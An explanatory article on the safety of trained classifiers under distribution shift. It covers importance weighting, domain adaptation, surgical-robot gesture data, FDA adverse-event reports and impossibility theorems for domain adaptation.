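# Safe classification when the training data come from an unknown distribution

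## What a trained classifier assumes about its data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages into wanted and unwanted, and the camera software in a driverless car sorts parts of an image into categories such as pedestrians, vehicles and road surface. Engineers usually build classifiers by supervised learning rather than writing the rules by hand. They collect examples labelled with the correct category, run an algorithm that searches for a rule that fits them, and then apply the rule to uncategorised inputs.

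The training distribution, or source, is the process that produced the labelled examples. The deployment distribution, or target, is the process that produces the inputs the classifier receives in use. Most classification theory treats them as the same, but in practice they often differ, for example when a car designed for American roads is driven in Britain or a hospital replaces its scanner. Statisticians can sometimes correct for the mismatch, but their methods use information about both distributions. That information is often missing in cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and control physical equipment such as a car or a surgical robot. In these systems, a wrong label can cause a physical action within a second.

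### Loss, risk and empirical risk

A classifier is a function h that takes the features x of an input and predicts a label h(x). The features are measurements of the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the label y is the correct category. A loss function L(h(x), y) measures how bad the prediction is. The simplest loss for classification is the zero-one loss, which is 0 when the predicted label is correct and 1 when it is wrong.

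The risk of a classifier is its expected loss over the distribution p(x, y) of inputs and labels, which Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, write as

R(h) = E[L(h(x), y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) p(x, y) dy dx

With the zero-one loss, R(h) is the probability of an error on the next input. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody knows p(x, y). What developers have is a sample of m labelled examples, and the average loss on that sample is the empirical risk:

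R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the function with the lowest R_emp from a family of candidates. As Cho (2025) explains in *Machine Learning*, a tiny change to a classifier's parameters usually doesn't change how many errors it makes, so a training algorithm can't use the zero-one loss to determine which way to adjust them. Developers therefore train on a smoother substitute loss and count errors when they evaluate the result.

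### Where the guarantee comes from

Why should a low average on old examples tell anyone about new ones? Suppose each example is an independent draw from p(x, y). Then the expected value of every single term L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) is R(h), and so is the expected value of their average. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out this short calculation, which makes the empirical risk an unbiased estimate of the risk. A classical inequality due to Hoeffding then limits how far the estimate is likely to stray. For a fixed classifier and n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

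R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.012. A classifier that errs on 3.8% of such a test set therefore has a true error rate of at most about 5%, with 95% confidence.

*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) notes that the inequality, which assumes a fixed classifier, does not automatically hold when the same examples are used both to fit the classifier and to evaluate it. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be picked. Learning theory corrects for this with a wider margin that grows with the richness of the set of candidate classifiers. For linear classifiers with ten features and the same 10,000 examples, the formula in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* gives a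 margin of about 28 percentage points instead of 1.2, which is one reason developers keep a separate test set.

Both versions require the expected value of each term to equal R(h), and this equality fails if the examples come from one distribution and the deployment inputs from another. The average then converges to the risk under the training distribution, R_source(h). Collecting more examples only makes it a more precise estimate of that risk.

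A cruder bound survives. In their lecture slides, Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, derive it for the case in which a fixed rule f determines every label:

R_target(h) ≤ R_source(h) + E_source|f_source(x) − f_target(x)| + d(p_source, p_target)

The middle term is the share of training inputs whose correct label would differ in deployment. The last is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of inputs. The motivating case is self-driving, where test data are hard to collect. Without any deployment data, developers cannot estimate either of the added terms, so the inequality holds but they cannot calculate the bound.

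### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution p(x, y) can be written as p(x) p(y|x) or as p(y) p(x|y). The standard types of distribution shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift ("covariates" is a statistical term for features), the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct label for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) cites a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

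In label shift, the reverse case, the frequency of the labels, p(y), changes while the appearance of each category, p(x|y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier trained in August on X-rays from patients, 0.1% of whom had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but far more patients have it.

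The labelling rule p(y|x) can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is usually called concept shift. For example, the name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so the right label for the same bottle depends on the region.

These types of shift need to be told apart because they require different corrections. Lipton and colleagues consider predicting pneumonia when the only feature is a cough. During an epidemic, the probability of pneumonia given a cough rises, so an analyst who assumes covariate shift, with p(y|x) unchanged, will underestimate how common the disease is. Real shifts also don't always fit one type. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) says that covariate and label shift are popular partly because they are computationally convenient, and reports the criticism that neither alone is sufficient for common adaptation tasks.

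### Importance weighting

Covariate shift has a well-known remedy, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in 2000. Start from the risk under the deployment distribution, and use the assumption that p(y|x) is common to both:

R_target(h) = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) p(y|x) p_target(x) dy dx

Multiply and divide by p_source(x):

R_target(h) = ∫∫ [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] L(h(x), y) p(y|x) p_source(x) dy dx

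The right-hand side is now an average over the training distribution, with each loss multiplied by a weight:

R_target(h) = E_source[w(x) L(h(x), y)], where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

Developers can estimate a classifier's error in deployment from training examples alone if they weight each example by how common it is in deployment relative to training. They can also train on the weighted losses, which favours a classifier suited to deployment conditions.

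Computing the weights requires a sample of deployment inputs, but not their labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift* estimates the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, using equal numbers of each. If this classifier gives an input a probability of 0.8 of coming from deployment, the input's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the probability is 0.5, meaning the classifier cannot tell the two sources apart, the weight is 1.

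The formula also requires the training distribution's support to contain the deployment distribution's. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives any probability. Without this condition, the formula's denominator is zero for some inputs that occur in deployment. The same chapter describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, which had nothing to do with the disease. According to the chapter, the startup asked for help, but conventional methods were unlikely to correct the mismatch. Reweighting the students' samples could not supply the missing data on healthy older men.

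Even when the supports overlap in theory, the method can fail in practice. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) calls overlap a very strong assumption when inputs have many dimensions, as images do, and points out that regions common in deployment but rare in training produce very large weights. A few examples can then dominate the estimate. Kimura and Hino describe variants that shrink the weights, for example by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

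The last condition is the unchanged labelling rule, which the derivation used in its first line. Unlabelled inputs cannot confirm it.

### What domain adaptation adds

Importance weighting is one technique for domain adaptation, which uses data from the deployment distribution, usually unlabelled, to adapt a classifier trained on another distribution. Domain adaptation covers other kinds of shift too. In the pneumonia case, Lipton and colleagues estimate the new rate of disease from the classifier's outputs and its known error rates. Suppose the classifier catches 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of healthy patients, figures consistent with the 0.1% it flagged in August. If it flags 5% of patients in January and the true rate is q, then 0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q) = 0.05, which gives q of about 8.3%. The clinic needs no new diagnoses to get this estimate, and can reweight its training examples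 to match it.

This relies on the assumption that p(x|y) has not changed. The task is impossible in general without some assumption linking the two distributions, and later proofs make this precise. Results on real shifts are mixed. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study of intensive-care records in which several leading strategies failed to improve predictions of death when the model was moved between hospitals. It adds that all such strategies assume access to samples from the deployment distribution.

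### A worked example: day, night and fog

A pedestrian detector might be trained on images that are 90% day and 10% night. If it is wrong on 2% of day images and 20% of night images, its average error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. The operator then uses it at night half the time.

| Condition | Share of training | Share of deployment | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 2% |
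| Night | 10% | 50% | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 20% |

The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%, almost three times the 3.8% error on the training data. The total-variation bound is much looser, at 3.8% + 40% = 43.8%. The weights can also change which classifier is chosen. A rival that errs on 4% of day images and 8% of night images averages 4.4% in training, so empirical risk minimisation would not select it. Its average error in deployment would be 6%, lower than the first classifier's 11%.

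Suppose the share of night driving, q, is unknown. The original detector's error is then 2% + 18% × q, which lies between 2% and 20%. Partial knowledge narrows this range. For example, if a timetable keeps night driving below 60%, the error stays below 12.8%. We assume throughout that nights in deployment resemble the nights in the training set, with similar street lighting and cameras.

Fog is a worse problem. If the training set contains no fog, p_source is zero there, so the weight is undefined, and there is no error rate to put in the table. If fog makes up 5% of deployment and the rest is split evenly between day and night, the total error is 10.45% plus one twentieth of the error in fog, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

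### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

Decision theorists distinguish risk from epistemic uncertainty. Under risk, the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known, so one can calculate an expected cost. Under epistemic uncertainty, the probabilities are wholly or partly unknown. The detector that runs half its hours at night is a case of risk, and the detector with an unknown share of night driving is a case of epistemic uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh base their 2016 definition of safety on this distinction.

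Machine learning researchers often use "epistemic uncertainty" a little differently, to mean the part of a model's uncertainty that more information would remove. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrasts it with aleatoric uncertainty, the noise that remains however much data one gathers. Someone who measures a table with a ruler ten times gets ten slightly different lengths, and an eleventh measurement will be as noisy as the first. But a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat does badly on cats because it has seen too few, and training it on more cats would fix that. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in how the field applies the two words. The uses of "epistemic" all involve missing knowledge, which includes not knowing the probabilities.

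Some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that a probability can express any ignorance. An operator with no idea of the share of night driving, q, could treat every value of q as equally likely, which gives an expected error of 2% + 18% × 0.5 = 11%. An operator who knows that half the driving is at night gets the same figure. But the second operator can plan on 11%, while the first may be running a detector that misses one time in five. The two cases might reasonably count as the same for an average over many fleets, but not for the safety of one fleet, where the case for keeping the distinction seems stronger.

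The share of night driving is also a known unknown, because someone has named it and could measure it. So is fog, if the engineers listed it but had no images of it. Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too dangerous or too expensive to collect, so such gaps can persist even in a careful project. An unknown unknown is a condition that nobody listed or sampled, so nobody gave it a probability. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) mentions a carnival or a cycling race as events that could put a self-driving car in conditions far outside its training data. Once someone lists a carnival, it becomes a known unknown, and the engineers can stage one on a test track. Spreading probability evenly, as the operator did with q, requires a list of events, so it does not help with events missing from that list.

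## Surgical robots and the 2016 argument about unknown training data

Engineers who build bridges and boilers also have to plan for conditions that nobody anticipated. Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who study risk, surveyed their methods and defined safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Varshney (2016) applied this definition to trained classifiers in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*. He developed the argument further with Homa Alemzadeh, an engineer who works on surgical robots, in a paper posted in 2016 and revised in 2017. Their cyber-physical examples are surgical robots and self-driving cars, including a fatal 2016 crash of a car on autopilot.

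Under this definition, an unwanted outcome is a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold. Empirical risk minimisation already reduces the risk of harm, but it minimises an average over training examples, which has no term for epistemic uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe several ways this omission can make a classifier unsafe.

The training examples may come from a different distribution than the deployment inputs. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that the distribution behind the examples sometimes "cannot be known", and that this rules out covariate-shift correction and domain adaptation. This claim needs some qualification.

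Even when the training distribution is the right one, some combinations of features can also be missing from the sample because they are too rare. Where examples are missing, the classifier's output depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the family of candidate functions. A linear classifier, for instance, extends its straight boundary into the empty region.

Finally, a system may make only a few predictions. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 5%. Over 20,000 patients, the observed rate will almost certainly fall between 4.5% and 5.5%. Over 20 patients, there is a 7.5% chance of three or more errors, a rate of at least 15%. A small group of patients can therefore experience a much higher error rate than the developers estimated, even if the estimate is correct.

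### Eight surgeons and a phantom

With most surgical robots, a surgeon sits at a console and a computer translates their hand movements into smaller movements of instruments inside the patient. Researchers train classifiers on recordings of these movements to recognise gestures, such as pushing a needle through tissue. They use the results to score surgeons' skill and automate repetitive tasks. Varshney and Alemzadeh worry that the training data often come from well-trained surgeons performing a few elementary tasks, and so may not represent a real operation.

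The standard data set is JIGSAWS, from Johns Hopkins University and Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robot. Eight surgeons used a da Vinci to suture, tie knots and pass needles on a phantom, an artificial stand-in for tissue. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (van Amsterdam, Clarkson and Stoyanov, 2021) lists 39 recordings of suturing, 36 of knot tying and 20 of needle passing, but *Evaluating the Task Generalization of Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Hutchinson, Reyes and colleagues, 2023) lists 28 of needle passing. In the systematic review *Technical skill assessment in minimally invasive surgery using artificial intelligence*, 21 of the 50 studies used JIGSAWS, and 46 used data from a single centre.

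The eight surgeons vary more in experience than Varshney and Alemzadeh's description suggests. *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (2021) reports that they rated their own expertise by hours of robotic experience, from fewer than 10 for novices to more than 100 for experts. Almost everything else stays the same. According to *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention*, the camera never moves, the workflow is fixed, and each demonstration lasts about a minute and a half and contains about 20 gestures. By comparison, *End to End AI System for Surgical Gesture Sequence Recognition* (2025) reports about 270 gestures in a ten-minute video of one stage of a real prostate operation. Although its data cover 23 surgeons, the researchers excluded 3% of the gestures because there were too few examples of them to train on.

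To measure how much a new surgeon affects accuracy, researchers train on seven of the eight JIGSAWS surgeons, test on the eighth, and repeat this for each surgeon. In their review, van Amsterdam and colleagues compare these results with tests on new recordings by surgeons already in the training data. With an unseen surgeon, accuracy on suturing fell from 82.2% to 74.0% for one early method and from 85.2% to 81.7% for another. The largest drop was from 82.0% to 67.8%. Later neural networks reached 90% on an unseen surgeon, so this shift looks manageable.

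A new task is much harder. Hutchinson and colleagues, whose group includes Alemzadeh, trained a neural network on the robot's movement data and compared the two kinds of test. They used one set of labels for gestures and another for "motion primitives", smaller actions such as grasp and push.

| Tested on | Trained on | Accuracy, gestures | Accuracy, motion primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing, new surgeon | Suturing | 84.6% | 52.6% |
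| Suturing | Needle passing | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Suturing | Needle passing and knot tying | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Knot tying, new surgeon | Knot tying | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Knot tying | Suturing and needle passing | 6.8% | 29.7% |

Knot tying shares only two gestures with the other tasks, so the network had no examples of most of the labels it needed, and reweighting the training set could not have supplied them. Motion primitives recur across tasks, which gave the network relevant examples. However, they are harder to recognise than gestures on a familiar task, and 29.7% is still poor.

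### From the phantom to tissue

Phantoms also look different from living tissue. Itzkovich, Sharon and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization of Deep Learning Gesture Classification in Robotic-Assisted Surgical Data*, found that a network trained on JIGSAWS did not generalise well to other laboratory recordings or to data resembling clinical surgery. Adding rotated copies of the training data helped with the laboratory recordings but not with the clinical-like data. Performance on the clinical-like data improved when they trained the network on such data, with the robot's joint angles as extra features.

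The same problem affects programs that control the robot, which choose movements instead of labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, trained such programs to pick up a needle with a da Vinci robot and gave each one 20 attempts on each surface. One type of neural network had these successes:

| Training data | Suture pad (phantom) | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken breast with fake blood |
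|---|---|---|---|
| 500 phantom demonstrations | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 phantom demonstrations | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 phantom demonstrations and 500 surgical videos | 17 | 10 | 4 |

Doubling the phantom data did not improve performance on tissue, but adding the surgical videos raised the success rate there by an average of 16.7 percentage points across three types of network. The videos came without records of the robot's movements, so the researchers estimated the movements from the images. When they set all the movement labels in the videos to zero, the gain was only 2.5 points.

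Some programs do transfer. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes one that controls an endoscope, a camera on a thin tube. Its developers refined it on a phantom and then tried it in pig tissue without adaptation, where it succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts. The other autonomous programs in the comparison succeeded between 2 and 7 times. In both studies, the researchers had to test on tissue to find out whether a good result on a phantom would carry over.

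### What happens in real operations

Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues had already studied what goes wrong with surgical robots in hospitals in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016). They searched reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2013, using software to extract details from the written descriptions. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in the United States in those years. The review *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* still describes their study as the most comprehensive source of data on such events.

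Most of the reports concern the machinery. In 14.7% of them, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and in 10.5% an instrument produced an electrical arc. The reports don't measure the errors of trained classifiers, but they do show that much can happen in an operating theatre that never happens on a phantom, and that serious events are rare. From 2007 onwards, there were about 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 procedures. At that rate, a data set of 103 real operations, the number of recordings Hutchinson and colleagues count in JIGSAWS, would have about a one in twelve chance of including a reported injury or death.

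The true rates are probably higher, because many events go unreported, so Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. Reports of all kinds rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 procedures in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, while the rate of injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant. The increase could reflect more malfunctions, more diligent reporting, or both.

### Estimating weights without knowing the source

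These results support Varshney and Alemzadeh's worry about training data, but not their claim that an unknown source rules out any correction. Nobody can write down the distribution behind JIGSAWS, but the recordings are a sample from it. If developers also have a sample of deployment inputs, they can estimate importance weights from the two samples alone.

A classifier that separates training inputs from deployment inputs can do this even when the samples differ in size, and Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, give the general formula. Let π_source and π_target be the two samples' shares of the combined data, and η(x) the classifier's probability that input x came from deployment. By Bayes' theorem,

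η(x) / (1 − η(x)) = π_target p_target(x) / (π_source p_source(x))

Rearranging gives the weight:

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x) = (π_source / π_target) × η(x) / (1 − η(x))

Neither distribution appears on the right-hand side. Suppose developers have 10,000 clips from the laboratory and 40,000 from operating theatres, and η is 0.8 for some clip. Its weight is (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 1. Clips like it are equally common in both places, and the classifier gives the operating theatre a higher probability only because that sample is larger.

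Kernel mean matching does without the classifier. It looks for weights wᵢ on the n training inputs xᵢ that make their weighted average match the average of the m deployment inputs zⱼ:

minimise ‖ (1/n) Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(zⱼ) ‖²

The function φ converts each input into a long, possibly infinite list of numbers. With a suitable φ, two distributions must be the same if they have the same average for every number in the list. The method also caps each weight and keeps the average weight close to 1.

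Estimated weights are never exact, but small errors may do little harm. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) proved in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* that, for a common family of learning algorithms, if the estimated weights differ from the perfect ones by a distance d, the classifier's risk changes by at most β × d. The constant β gets smaller as the algorithm penalises complicated rules more heavily.

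### When the argument holds

All of this requires inputs from deployment, which may not exist before a system's first use. Hospitals record many operations, but a gesture classifier that works on movement data needs records from the robot itself. Chen and colleagues note that regulations and manufacturers often restrict access to such records from hospitals. Without these records, developers cannot estimate η, and Varshney and Alemzadeh's conclusion still holds.

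It also stands if the supports do not overlap, for example if every image of real tissue looks unlike every image of a phantom. With partial overlap, a few examples can dominate the estimate. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, 1 / Σ w̃ᵢ², where the w̃ᵢ are the weights rescaled to sum to 1. If one example out of 1,000 has half the total weight and the rest share the other half equally, the effective sample size is about 4. Laghuvarapu and colleagues propose leaving out the deployment inputs that have little support in the training data. Their results then apply only to the remaining inputs.

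Weighting isn't always worthwhile, even when the supports overlap. In the simulations in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), an estimator trained without weights could outperform weighted ones, even when the researchers knew the true ratio. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that no efficient method can solve every case of the problem, so any solution has to assume something about the distributions or the function to be learned.

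How the examples got into the training set matters as well. Cortes and colleagues imagine that nature draws examples from the deployment distribution but only some of them reach the developers. Let s = 1 if an example does. Its correct weight is then

w = Pr[s = 1] / Pr[s = 1 | x, y]

If selection depends only on the features x, developers can estimate the denominator, which is an input's chance of selection, from unlabelled data. For example, if some kind of input appears 200 times in the full data and 50 of those are in the training set, its estimated chance of selection is 25%. If selection also depends on the label y, unlabelled data are not enough.

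Suppose a classifier predicts complications from information recorded before an operation. Hospitals release all their records of uneventful operations but only one in five of those with complications. In one group of similar patients, the true complication rate is 10%, so out of 1,000 operations the developers receive records of 900 uneventful ones and 20 with complications, a rate of 2.2%. The developers know they received 92% of the group's cases, but they can only use that figure to give every case in the group the same weight, which leaves the rate at 2.2%. The same error can occur if selection depends on an unrecorded variable that affects the label. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) proposes a correction for this kind of selection, but the correction requires a model of the selection process.

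Merging data from several sources still gives a sample from a mixture, but it causes a problem if the sources used different labelling rules and nobody recorded which source each example came from. Hutchinson and colleagues worked with three data sets whose gesture labels were incompatible. One had no gesture labels, and another defined gestures almost as narrowly as motion primitives. They could combine the data only because every recording had a standard set of motion-primitive labels.

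Both samples can go out of date. The annual number of robotic procedures in the FDA study grew tenfold between 2006 and 2013. Weights based on the operations of 2006 might have been wrong for those of 2013, and only newer data could have shown whether they were.

### Resignations at IBM

Varshney and Alemzadeh also describe a case from IBM, where Varshney and his colleagues built a classifier to predict which employees would resign in the next six months. The training set used employees who had resigned as positive examples and current employees as negative ones. Some current employees were about to resign, so their labels were wrong, but nobody could yet tell which ones.

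A few of the most predictive features turned out to reflect a contract requirement. IBM had acquired another company whose staff had to stay for a fixed period, and the training data covered them during that period. The pattern would disappear once the period ended.

Importance weighting would probably have missed this, even though the developers had plenty of deployment inputs and the supports overlapped. Suppose the data recorded which employees came from the acquired company, but not when their contracts would release them. The same people would be working at IBM shortly before and after the release date, with almost the same recorded features, so their weights would stay close to 1 while their chance of resigning rose sharply.

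The data also included an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and no similar employees. Any prediction for that employee would have come from inductive bias alone, so the system passed such cases to a person to inspect.

### Four strategies from engineering

Varshney and Alemzadeh take four general strategies for safety from Möller and Hansson and look for a counterpart to each in machine learning.

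Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, filling an airship with helium rather than hydrogen removes the fire hazard from the gas, because helium does not burn. For classifiers, the 2016 paper recommends using models that people can interpret and leaving out features that do not cause the outcome.

A safety reserve is the margin between the load a structure is designed for and the load that would break it. The counterpart in machine learning is to choose a classifier that performs tolerably well under the worst distribution it might plausibly meet. For surgery, the 2016 paper cites planning methods that allow for uncertainty about the task before the operation begins.

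A system with safe fail, such as an electrical fuse, remains safe when it stops working. A classifier can decline to answer and hand the case to a person if there is time. Surgical teams already do something similar with the whole robot. In the FDA reports, they switched to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% of cases, restarted the system in 3.1% and rescheduled the procedure in 2.5%.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the system's core function, such as audits, training and posted warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest publishing training data so that outsiders can look for problems, and designing software that warns inexperienced users when they set up a model badly. They also propose simulating control failures, noisy sensors and mistaken commands from novices to see whether a surgical robot still makes safe decisions, although simulation helps only with known unknowns, meaning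 problems that designers can anticipate.

### Interpretable and causal features

The IBM project is Varshney and Alemzadeh's best evidence for inherently safe design. The team insisted on a model made of readable rules and discovered the effect of the acquisition by reading them. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not think that explaining a complicated model afterwards provides the same protection, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions. They accept that a simpler model may score worse on test data that resemble the training data.

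Reading the rules works if the reader understands the features. An employee's length of service is easy to understand, but a list of pixel values or joint velocities is much harder to inspect. The reader also has to know enough to recognise a quirk. Someone unfamiliar with the acquisition might have thought the same rule reasonable.

They also recommend excluding features that have no causal connection to the outcome, because causal relationships are more likely than coincidences to hold when circumstances change. Hutchinson and colleagues removed one hazard by using only movement data, which smoke or a dirty lens cannot affect. Their classifier still failed on unfamiliar tasks, so this choice dealt with only one kind of shift.

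Developers first have to know the causal structure, which is difficult because several causal structures can usually explain the same pattern of features and labels in a training set. Developers need experiments or outside knowledge to choose between them. If they learn the structure from the training set, they are relying on the data whose origin was in doubt.

The IBM case raises another problem for this proposal. The contracts did cause people to stay, so a rule that kept only causal features could have kept the contract feature. The model lacked the date on which the contracts would stop having this effect. Causal knowledge would have helped the developers choose which variable to record.

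Dropping a feature may not remove its influence either, because other features may be correlated with it. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge this in discussing a model they worked on for approving loans for solar panels in rural India, where an applicant's surname often indicates religion and caste. Using the surname made the predictions slightly more accurate and less fair, but deleting it does not ensure fairness. Similarly, if the IBM team had deleted the field for the acquired company, a model might have recovered much of the same information from employees' start dates or office locations.

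### Why advertising is exempt

Varshney and Alemzadeh do not ask for any of this in what they call data products, such as advertising, media recommendations and spam filters. Varshney had earlier drawn this distinction by dividing applications into two groups. Type A includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where a prediction can profoundly affect someone's life. Type B includes choosing the top story on a news site or the compression level of a video stream. He argues that minimising average error is enough for Type B.

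One reason is that mistakes in Type B do little harm. The other is that developers have far more data. They may train on billions of examples and can run A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of a system. In Varshney's examples, low harm and plentiful data go together, though he sees no reason in principle why they should.

The argument about data fits the conditions for importance weighting well. A company that constantly tests its system on current users has a steady supply of deployment inputs, often with recorded outcomes, so it knows its deployment distribution fairly well.

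The argument about harm is more debatable. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider someone who sees an advertisement for a lower-paid job instead of a better one and ends up worse off. They exclude this from safety because the harm is delayed and hypothetical. But a large advertising system could affect many people this way, and its developers might never find out, because an A/B test that counts clicks does not record what jobs people end up with.

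## Two problems no learner can tell apart: the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Developers may have no guarantee that domain adaptation will work, even with an unlimited sample of deployment inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies learners, which are algorithms that turn data into a classifier. Each learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution. The paper proves that some popular assumptions about how the two distributions are related do not guarantee a good classifier, whichever learner developers use and however much data it receives. A learner with less information cannot do better, so the result also covers systems whose training or deployment distribution is unknown.

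### Three assumptions and an error bound

All labels in the theorems are 0 or 1. A learner succeeds if, with high probability, its classifier's error in deployment is only slightly higher than that of the best classifier in a family H of candidates. Ben-David and colleagues examine three assumptions that might make success possible.

The most popular is covariate shift, under which the correct label for each input stays the same.

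Another is that the two input distributions are close. Total variation distance counts every difference between them, so the theorems use a more lenient distance that depends on H:

d = max over h, h′ in H of | Pr_source[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_target[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |

This ignores any difference between the distributions that does not affect how often two candidates disagree. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, and the number of inputs they need depends on how rich H is, not on the distributions.

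The remaining assumption is that some candidate does well on both distributions. Its total error is called the joint error:

λ = min over h in H of [ R_source(h) + R_target(h) ]

If d and λ are both small, a classifier that does well in training also does well in deployment. For every h in H,

R_target(h) ≤ R_source(h) + d + λ

To prove the bound, let h* be the candidate with the lowest joint error. On a deployment input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, so R_target(h) ≤ R_target(h*) + Pr_target[h ≠ h*]. By the definition of d, the probability that they disagree is at most d higher in deployment than in training. In training, they can disagree only when one of them is wrong, which has probability at most R_source(h) + R_source(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

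For example, if a classifier errs on 2% of training inputs, d is 3% and λ is 1%, it errs on at most 6% of deployment inputs. The bound does not assume covariate shift, and it applies to a classifier trained only on the labelled examples, without the deployment sample. Ben-David (2012) remarks in his lecture slides, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, that guarantees for such learners can be read as showing when domain adaptation is not needed.

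The 2010 theorems settle whether a better learner, one that does use the deployment inputs, could succeed without a small d or a small λ.

### The same data with opposite answers

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1. Each candidate classifier assigns label 1 to inputs up to its threshold and label 0 to inputs above it. Training inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Their correct label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 everywhere else. Deployment inputs are uniformly distributed between 0.9 and 1.

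No threshold fits the training data perfectly. A threshold of 0.7 misclassifies only the 10% of training inputs above 0.9, while a threshold of 1 misclassifies the 20% between 0.7 and 0.9. Plain empirical risk minimisation therefore picks 0.7.

Importance weighting picks a threshold of 1. Deployment inputs are ten times as dense as training inputs above 0.9 and absent below it, so training examples above 0.9 get a weight of 10 and those below it get 0. All the examples with nonzero weight have label 1, and a threshold of 1 classifies them all correctly.

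Which method is better depends on the deployment labels, which neither method uses:

| Method | Threshold | Training error | Deployment error if all labels are 1 | Deployment error if all labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.7 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Importance weighting | 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% |

The labelled examples, the unlabelled inputs and the distance d, which is 0.9, are the same in both cases. The joint error is 0.2 if the labels are 1 and 0.1 if they are 0. So a candidate with a fairly low joint error exists either way, but the developers don't know which one it is. The error bound doesn't help, because it exceeds 100% when d is 0.9.

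However, this example violates covariate shift if the deployment labels are all 0, because training inputs above 0.9 had label 1. A developer who is confident that covariate shift holds can rule that case out and use importance weighting, which then works. To show that covariate shift isn't enough, Ben-David and colleagues had to change the example so that both cases satisfy it.

### The proof

They did this by using two distributions with no inputs in common. Above 0.9, the training inputs could be 0.901, 0.903 and so on up to 0.999, and the deployment inputs could be 0.902, 0.904 and so on up to 1. Covariate shift requires only inputs that occur in both distributions to keep the same label, so the deployment labels can be all 1 or all 0 without breaking the assumption. The best thresholds are the same as before, so the joint error is still 0.2 or 0.1, and narrower intervals make it as small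 as one likes.

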